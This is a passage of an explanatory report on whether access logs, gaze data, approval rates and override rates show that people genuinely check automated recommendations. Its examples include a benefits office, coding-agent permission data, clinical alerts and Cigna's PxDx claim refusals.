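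People can also catch planted errors by being suspicious of everything. An experiment with 290 people in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used two scores to separate suspicion from the ability to tell cases apart. For the benefits office, let H be the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, F the share of correct ones they reject, and Z the function that converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve.

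sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 70% | 85% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 10% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Criterion | 0.38 | −0.18 |

Team B catches more errors, but it is slightly worse at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. Its lower criterion shows that it rejects recommendations more readily.

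Asking participants to think aloud is most useful before the main study. Warren and colleagues did this while designing their fact-checking experiment. In the first three sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, because they had unlimited time and could settle the claim themselves. A log would have shown them opening documents, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for checking the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and changed the choice from "True" or "False" to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research". Two more participants tried the new version and paid more attention to the AI. These sessions revealed a fault in the original design, but five people are too few to show how common either behaviour is.

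### Gaze alongside clicks

Eye tracking is good at detecting reading that logs don't record. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze and clicks of 36 people using search pages modelled on Google's, with an AI-written overview above ten ordinary results. On average, people looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds and the ordinary results for 14.8 seconds. The overview contained no links, so a log of opened pages would have missed the part of the screen that people read most.

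Google's real overviews contained links, but Allawati and colleagues removed them because they caused problems with the eye-tracking equipment. Using eye tracking therefore removed one of the actions that a click log would normally record. In pilot tests, people took longer when the researcher stayed in the room, so the researcher left during the main study.

Eye tracking can also show which parts of an open item people neglect, while a log would show only that the item was open. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, found that computer-aided detection changed how long they looked at abnormalities and how much of the lungs their gaze covered.

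Different gaze measures can give conflicting results, just as counts of clicks and seconds did in the hiring experiment. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review code written by people, with some passages falsely labelled as the work of an AI tool. Participants' eyes rested longer on passages with the label, by up to 60 per cent for more complex code. The researchers also used the length of eye movements to measure thoroughness, since shorter movements suggest closer reading. That length stayed about the same whether or not a passage had the label.

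Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not measure whether anyone found them. The extra time could therefore mean better checking, or just slower reading of passages people expected to be difficult.

Gaze data may become easier to collect. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. It also saves the text on the screen so an analyst can see what was displayed. A benefits office could use a similar tool to find out whether reviewers look at the panels they open, though many staff would probably object to a camera.

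### Does attention go to the error?

If errors attract attention, gaze might also show which errors people notice. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*. They measured covert attention, which can shift towards something without the eyes moving, and did not use an eye tracker.

Two shapes appeared on a screen and each flickered once, at the same moment or up to a tenth of a second apart. Participants said which had flickered first. When both flicker together, someone who attends to them equally should choose each one half the time. Someone who chooses the left shape 60 per cent of the time is giving it an *attentional weight*, or share of attention, of 0.6. The researchers also estimated *attentional capacity*, the number of flickers a person could process per second. If one shape has weight w and flickers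 t seconds before the other, and capacity is C, the chance of correctly naming it as first is:

P = 1 − (1 − w) × e^(−C × w × t)

In the first experiment, 32 students also sorted shapes into two types. The easier shapes received about 55 per cent of their attention, although the researchers had expected the harder ones to attract more. In the second experiment, 51 students saw a classification of both shapes and were told to imagine that it came from an AI. After judging the flickers, they said whether the classification was right for each shape.

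When one shape was classified correctly and the other wrongly, people split their attention evenly, with a 95 per cent interval of 49 to 51 per cent for the wrongly classified shape. Attentional capacity averaged 112 flickers per second when both classifications were right and 106 when both were wrong. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −2 to 14, so the evidence for a drop is weak. A drop of that size would also have little practical effect. With equal weights and a lead of 17 milliseconds, the formula shows the chance of judging the order correctly falling from 80.3 to 79.3 per cent. The drop in capacity was unrelated to how well people judged the classifications.

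An office should therefore be careful about judging clicks against gaze. Suppose reviewers open a clearly printed payslip more often than a badly scanned letter, and look at it for longer. The two measures would match, but both might reflect how easy the payslip is to read. Gaze is a reasonable test of whether reviewers looked at an opened panel, but it doesn't reliably show whether they noticed that the panel contradicted the recommendation.

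This experiment was quite unlike office work because the students had three seconds to judge each classification. A reviewer with several minutes might go back to a contradiction, as the AutoCAMS students who caught the wrong diagnosis seem to have done when they slowed down. The easier shapes were also mostly blue, which stood out slightly more from the grey background than the harder red ones, but Peters and colleagues think colour is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

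### TraceMind: predicting what people remember

*TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of logs with memory. In the study, 62 people each wrote an announcement for a club trip, an advertisement for a roommate or an announcement for a lecture, with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The chat was on the left of the screen and the draft was on the right. The software recorded the pointer's position about ten times a second, along with scrolling, copying, editing and what was visible.

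After a participant submitted the notice, GPT-5.4 split it into single facts and wrote up to 20 questions about them, each with four options. A question might ask which amenity the advertisement had listed. Together, participants answered correctly on 881 of 1,187 facts (74.2 per cent).

Some correct answers were probably guesses. Blind guessing among four options gives one right answer for every three wrong ones, so if all 306 wrong answers were blind guesses, about 100 of the correct answers would be guesses too. The real number may be lower, perhaps because the wrong options were especially tempting. Answers with the lowest confidence rating were right only 10.2 per cent of the time, well below the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing.

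TraceMind is a model that predicts from the log whether someone will recognise a fact. It first finds every place where the fact appeared in the chat and in earlier drafts, even in different words, and works out where each version was on the screen. It then makes three separate predictions, based on pointer movements near the text, the sequence of actions over the session, and 40 measures of behaviour such as revisiting a fact or checking the chat before revising the draft. Finally, it combines them:

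log odds of recognition = a × log odds from pointer + b × log odds from sequence + c × log odds from behaviour

The weights a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. The researchers always tested the model on people whose data it had not learned from.

### How well the logs predicted memory

The main score for these predictions is *AUROC*, the chance that a model ranks a random fact that someone took in above a random fact that someone missed. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect ranking gives 100 per cent.

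An access count can be scored the same way. Suppose three reviewers who took in the employer's letter made six, four and two requests, and two who missed it made five and one. Pairing each reviewer who took it in with each who missed it gives six pairs. The reviewer who took it in made more requests in four of them, so the AUROC is 67 per cent. A tie would count as half.

| Information used to predict recognition | AUROC |
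|---|---|
| Conventional interaction statistics, such as time on screen, clicks, scrolling and number of edits | 62.3% |
| The fact's text and context, with no record of behaviour | 65.0% |
| The 40 measures of revisiting, revising and cross-checking | 71.4% |
| Full TraceMind model | 81.2% |

The conventional statistics, which are the closest to an ordinary access log, predicted what readers remembered no better than the text and context did. The 2.7-point difference between them could easily be chance. Some facts are easier to remember whatever the reader does, so an evaluator should check whether a log improves on a prediction made without it.

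The full model did much better, partly because it tracked each fact through the whole session. When the researchers linked behaviour only to the fact's place in the final draft, AUROC fell to 72.9 per cent. Pointer movements were useful only if the model included those near the text. Movements strictly inside the text's boundaries gave an AUROC of 52.8 per cent on their own, close to chance.

Even the full model would often be wrong about individual facts. Averaged over different cut-offs, about 49 per cent of the facts it flagged as missed had been missed, compared with 26 per cent for facts flagged at random. The flags could help a writer choose what to reread, but they would be a poor basis for accusing someone of not reading.

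Mei, Cai and colleagues also grouped the facts by how long they had been visible and how actively people had engaged with them. Engagement included clicking nearby, revisiting, revising, copying, and moving between the chat and the draft. The table shows the estimated share of facts in each group that people recognised.

| | Low engagement | High engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Short time on screen | 67.0% | 71.5% |
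| Long time on screen | 75.3% | 81.8% |

The effect of engagement was statistically significant only for facts that had been on screen for a long time. People recognised two thirds of the facts with the least exposure and engagement, and just over four fifths of those with the most. Similarly, they recognised 67.7 per cent of the chatbot's facts that they never edited in the draft and 79.4 per cent of those they revised repeatedly. But people chose what to revise, so revising a fact may not have helped them remember it.

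Asking people how sure they were would have missed many failures, because they gave 102 wrong answers, a third of the total, with high confidence. They had gone back to the fact in the draft for about 43 per cent of these answers, compared with 57 per cent of the answers that were confident and right. Five of the 40 behaviour measures, including this one, differed significantly between confident wrong answers and confident right ones, although about two would be likely to differ by chance.

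The participants were all aged 18 to 30, and most were experienced chatbot users in China. No person independently checked the questions. A correct answer shows only that someone recognised a fact straight afterwards, not that they understood it or could tell whether it was true.

TraceMind didn't test whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, which is its biggest limitation for judging automated recommendations. Benefits reviewers also do much less editing than people writing a notice, so their logs would lack some of the behaviour the model used.

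### A validation plan for the benefits office

Suppose the office wants to know whether reviewers with higher access counts are more likely to take in decisive evidence. It prepares a test claim modelled on the first benefits example, with a wrong refusal and an employer's letter that appears only in the earnings panel. It tells staff that it sometimes uses test claims, but not when, and prevents decisions on those claims from taking effect.

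Before the test, five colleagues receive the file and a warning that something in it contradicts the recommendation. If any of them can't find the contradicting letter or understand why it matters, the office rewrites the claim. In a similar check by Kates and colleagues, people who knew to look for the stray text found it easily.

Each reviewer first receives a matching claim in which the letter confirms that the job continues, so the refusal is correct. The claim with the contradiction comes later, among ordinary work. H is the rate at which reviewers reject the refusal in the contradictory claim, and F is the rate at which they reject it in the matching claim. The sensitivity score calculated from these rates shows whether reviewers can tell the two claims apart or just reject a lot of recommendations.

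As soon as a reviewer decides the claim with the contradiction, the screen hides the file and displays one question: "What did the file show about the claimant's current employment?" The recommendation implies that the claimant still has a job, so a reviewer who infers the answer from it will answer wrongly. Two people mark the answers without seeing the log.

Each reviewer gets the question only once, because after answering it they would probably read the next file more carefully. The office completes the test within a week, as Kates and colleagues did with their doctors, so that word has less time to spread.

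The plan needs about 120 reviewers, probably from several offices. If half of them take in the letter, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AUROC will extend roughly 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. With 30 reviewers, it would extend about 20 points, which is too wide to tell a useful count from a useless one. Comparing two screen designs would take a similar number of people. Kates and colleagues calculated that they needed 96 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct identification from 30 to 60 per cent.

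The office sets two rules before anyone sees the data:

- The access count is unusable as evidence of what reviewers took in if the whole confidence interval for its AUROC is below 70 per cent.
- An opened earnings panel doesn't count as evidence that someone read the letter unless at least 80 per cent of those who opened it can answer the question.

Both thresholds are judgements about how much error the office can tolerate, and an office that uses its log to discipline people should set them higher. If the AUROC interval includes 70 per cent, the office needs more data before relying on the count.

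Suppose the access count has an AUROC of 56 per cent, with an interval from 45 to 67 per cent.

| | Opened the earnings panel | Left it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the job had ended | 44 | 2 |
| Did not know | 36 | 38 |

The access count fails because its whole interval is below 70 per cent. The opened panel fails too, because only 55 per cent of the reviewers who opened it could answer the question. A closed panel would still be a useful warning, since 38 of the 40 reviewers who left it closed didn't know that the job had ended.

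## Logs from systems in everyday use

Everyday logs are much harder to interpret than experimental ones. When the benefits office builds a test claim, it can make sure it knows that the refusal is wrong and which panel contains the evidence. On ordinary claims, it usually doesn't know whether the refusal is wrong or which panel would show that.

Staff also share work and check things outside the software. One reviewer may read a whole file and explain it to a colleague, who later decides the claim in ten seconds. The log then shows that the reviewer opened six panels and that the colleague decided the claim without opening any.

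When most cases are easy, the agreement rate is also a poor measure of how well people check recommendations. Suppose the system is right on 980 of 1,000 claims. A perfect reviewer accepts 98 per cent of its recommendations, and a reviewer who never looks at the evidence accepts 100 per cent. Someone who rejects 20 recommendations at random has the same 98 per cent rate as the perfect reviewer, but will usually catch none of the errors.

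### Searches that end without a click

For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing during March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI-written summary with links to sources.

| What people did next | Summary on the page | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
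| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew's data don't include whether each summary was correct or whether the person got what they wanted, so a missing click isn't enough to conclude that people trust the summaries without checking them. It could mean satisfaction, over-reliance or a loss of interest. Someone who asks when the clocks go back, reads the right date and closes the browser leaves the same record as someone who accepts a wrong dose for a medicine.

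Some of the gap between 8 and 15 per cent may also come from the kind of search rather than from the summaries. Summaries appeared for 53 per cent of searches with ten or more words, but only 8 per cent of those with one or two. A person who types the name of a shop probably wants its website and will click, whereas a person who types a full question may want only a one-sentence answer.

The researchers had a list of the web addresses each person visited, with times, and inferred the rest. They ran every search again between 7 and 17 April to see whether it produced a summary, so for some searches they recorded a page more than five weeks newer than the one the person saw. They counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds, even if the person had only switched to another program to write down the answer. They also matched clicks against only the first three links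 in each summary, so the 1 per cent figure may be slightly low, though a few missed clicks would not change the overall result much.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked for permission before each action by default. Its logs record two kinds of supervision: approving an action beforehand and interrupting the agent while it works.

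Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gained experience with an agent, they became less likely to approve each action individually but more likely to interrupt it. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. An auditor who had only the approval data would conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising, and one who had only the interruption data might conclude that they had become more distrustful.

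Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. People who approve every step have little reason to interrupt the agent, while those who let it run have to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the product may have left before they became experienced. Anthropic describes the gradual shift as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some of it may just be users changing a default setting to suit themselves.

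In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding-agent logs, users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and pushed back against the agent's response after about 46 per cent of prompts. They pushed back about as often whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left all of it to the agent. But code left entirely to the agent introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code that people and agents wrote together. Pushback may have failed to catch the extra flaws because users were objecting to how the program looked or behaved and never examined its security.

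Approval rates depend heavily on what people are approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual actions but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. The company suspects that many people approve actions reflexively, which its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". But most of the actions are probably safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

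Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

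This is much better evidence of poor checking than the 97 per cent approval rate, but the testers worked in an artificial environment where a destroyed file wouldn't have mattered to them, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could partly be due to differences between testers, since those who click quickly also get through more requests.

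Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automated check to replace most permission requests. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but the comparison doesn't show how many safe commands it would also have blocked.

A developer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), gives some support from outside the company. Developers who found monitoring more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand.

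The automated check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Approvals per session will show a sharp fall across that month because the software stopped prompting users for permission. By June, 62 per cent of users had already turned off permission checks at some point or opted out of further requests for a certain kind of command, so the 97 per cent figure covers only the requests that remained.

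### Overridden alerts in clinical records

Hospital record systems keep audit logs of who opened which part of a patient's record and when, largely so that hospitals can catch staff who look without a good reason. The same logs can show whether a doctor opened the blood results before prescribing. They are least reliable where people work in teams. If a nurse opens the results and reads them aloud to the doctor, the log records only the nurse's access, and the doctor appears not to have checked them.

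Many hospitals also track the *override rate*, the share of safety alerts that clinicians dismiss. A high rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because some overrides are appropriate. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians had overridden 52.6 per cent of 157,483 alerts. They checked a sample of the overrides against the patients' records and judged about half to be appropriate.

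| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians were mostly right to ignore the allergy alerts, which suggests that the hospital should fix those alerts. But they were mostly wrong to ignore the kidney alerts, and patients may have received unsuitable medicines or doses as a result. A hospital that looked only at the first column would treat these as the same problem.

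A low override rate isn't reassuring either. The medical students in the prescribing experiment followed 65 per cent of false alarms, and a hospital dashboard would show this as good compliance.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica later explained that the figure came from internal spreadsheets tracking how fast the doctors worked.

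Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't an approved combination, the system flags the claim for refusal. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

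An average can hide a few long reviews among many short ones, but there is a limit to how many. If the average time per claim is *m* seconds, and reading a file takes at least *t* seconds, then

share of files read ≤ m ÷ t

Otherwise, the time spent reading would exceed the total time recorded. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims took 100 hours.

| Shortest time needed to read a file | Largest possible share read | Out of 300,000 claims |
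|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 36,000 |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 12,000 |
| 1 minute | 2% | 6,000 |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 1,200 |

Even without timing data, the number of decisions can limit how long a reviewer could have spent on each, on average. According to the spreadsheets, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Someone who worked 40 hours a week and did nothing else would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

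These limits assume that the spreadsheets are accurate and that nobody else had read the files first. ProPublica has some evidence for the second assumption. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped develop PxDx, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

A similar calculation doesn't work for long times. If the average had been five minutes, the doctors might have read every file, read one file in ten for 50 minutes each and ignored the rest, or left files open while doing something else. The laboratory studies also found that people sometimes fail to take in evidence even when they look at it.

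### What Cigna and the court said

Cigna disputes much of this account. In its public reply, the company describes PxDx as simple software for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it handles, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. The trade publication Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that these claims go to a doctor for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

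After publication, Cigna sent ProPublica four specific objections, none of which concerned the 1.2-second figure. But in its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph that contained it.

The company's better argument is that doctors didn't need to read these claims. In an earlier court filing, Cigna (2024) called the article misleading and argued that PxDx identifies treatments that a patient's plan doesn't cover. If coverage depends only on whether two codes match, opening the file would add no relevant information. The 1.2 seconds would then show that the doctor's signature was a formality, but not that the refusals were wrong.

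One case in ProPublica's report suggests that the files sometimes did matter. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test and upheld the refusal on appeal. It paid after an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified. A single case can't show how often this happened, and neither can the appeals data. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If 50 refusals in 1,000 were wrong and people appealed at that rate regardless of the merits, only two or three of the wrong ones would be appealed.

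Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, where Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx met this promise. The judge disagreed and rejected the idea that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

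California law requires a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make such refusals, and the judge also reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. But at this stage a judge has to assume that the patients' factual allegations are true. The ruling doesn't decide the merits, as Courthouse News explains.

Missing records helped Cigna in the same ruling. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that no such letters existed for three of the patients. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge accepted the missing letters as evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use.

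The case had not reached trial by August 2026. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and trial was set for 30 November 2027. Those documents may show how Cigna calculated the 1.2 seconds. The patients' case would be much stronger if the timer started when a doctor opened a batch than if it recorded only the final click.

### What regulators ask for

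The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules on logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the systems work. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

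Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires these people to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither the logging rules nor the oversight rules treat an access count or an agreement rate as evidence that oversight took place. Article 12 also doesn't generally require a log of what the reviewer opened. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. The benefits office could keep every log that Article 12 requires without recording whether anyone opened the earnings panel.

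The Act originally applied these duties to uses such as benefits decisions from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An office should check the current text of the Act before relying on the later date.

In its guidance on AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why. It expects reviewers to weigh up the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

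Under this approach, a high agreement rate is a reason to ask for more evidence. The guidance sets no threshold and doesn't list clicks as proof of a genuine assessment. An access log could help an office answer the regulator's questions, particularly if it showed which evidence reviewers opened before rejecting a recommendation, but relying on the log alone would be risky.

### When reviewers know that clicks count

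Suppose half of the reviewers in an office are careful and open the earnings panel on 80 per cent of claims, while the other half are careless and open it on 20 per cent. If the log shows that a reviewer opened the panel on a particular claim, there is an 80 per cent chance that the reviewer is careful.

Now the manager sets a target for opening the panel. The careful reviewers reach 98 per cent and the careless ones 95 per cent. The chance that an opening came from a careful reviewer falls to 51 per cent, barely better than chance. The office's average has risen from 50 to 96.5 per cent, so the manager may well report a large improvement. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target.

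A minimum view time makes cheating take longer, but a reviewer can still open the panel and look at their phone. If many views last between ten and eleven seconds after a ten-second minimum is introduced, some reviewers are probably just waiting for the time to pass. Another sign is that a reviewer opens the panels in screen order on every claim, whatever the reason for the refusal. Neither sign proves that a reviewer didn't read anything, and both will become less common once staff learn that analysts look for them.

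Speed targets can make the problem worse. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A reviewer with both a speed target and a click target can meet both by opening each panel and immediately closing it. The office would learn more from its access counts if it used them to find slow panels and excessive workloads rather than to appraise individual reviewers.

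### Privacy and planted claims

A log detailed enough to show how someone checks claims also shows when they take breaks, how much they slow down in the afternoon, and perhaps that they are ill. The UK Information Commissioner's Office expects employers to tell workers what they monitor and why, and to choose the least intrusive method that works. An AI system that scored reviewers from their logs could itself be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers.

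A secret log would be harder for reviewers to game, but secrecy is difficult to reconcile with those duties. The office can reduce the intrusion by removing names before analysis, reporting results by team, and deleting detailed timings once it neither needs them nor has a duty to keep them. It also has to protect claimants, because a list of who opened which medical evidence reveals something about their health.

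Planted claims avoid much of this conflict because the office can announce them and clicking quickly through the panels won't help anyone pass. They also solve the problem of easy cases, as Anthropic's dangerous command did. The office would still need matching correct claims, as in its validation plan.

Planted claims are a poor way to judge individual reviewers because each reviewer sees so few of them. If 20 reviewers each receive five wrong recommendations in a year and catch 60 of the 100, the office can estimate its overall catch rate at roughly 50 to 69 per cent. But a good reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors in the long run has a 26 per cent chance of missing at least two of their five, and a poor one who catches half has a 19 per cent chance of catching at least four.

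The planted files should describe invented claimants, because altering a real person's file could delay their rent payment. If most reviewers miss an error in the same panel, that may be a reason to redesign the panel.
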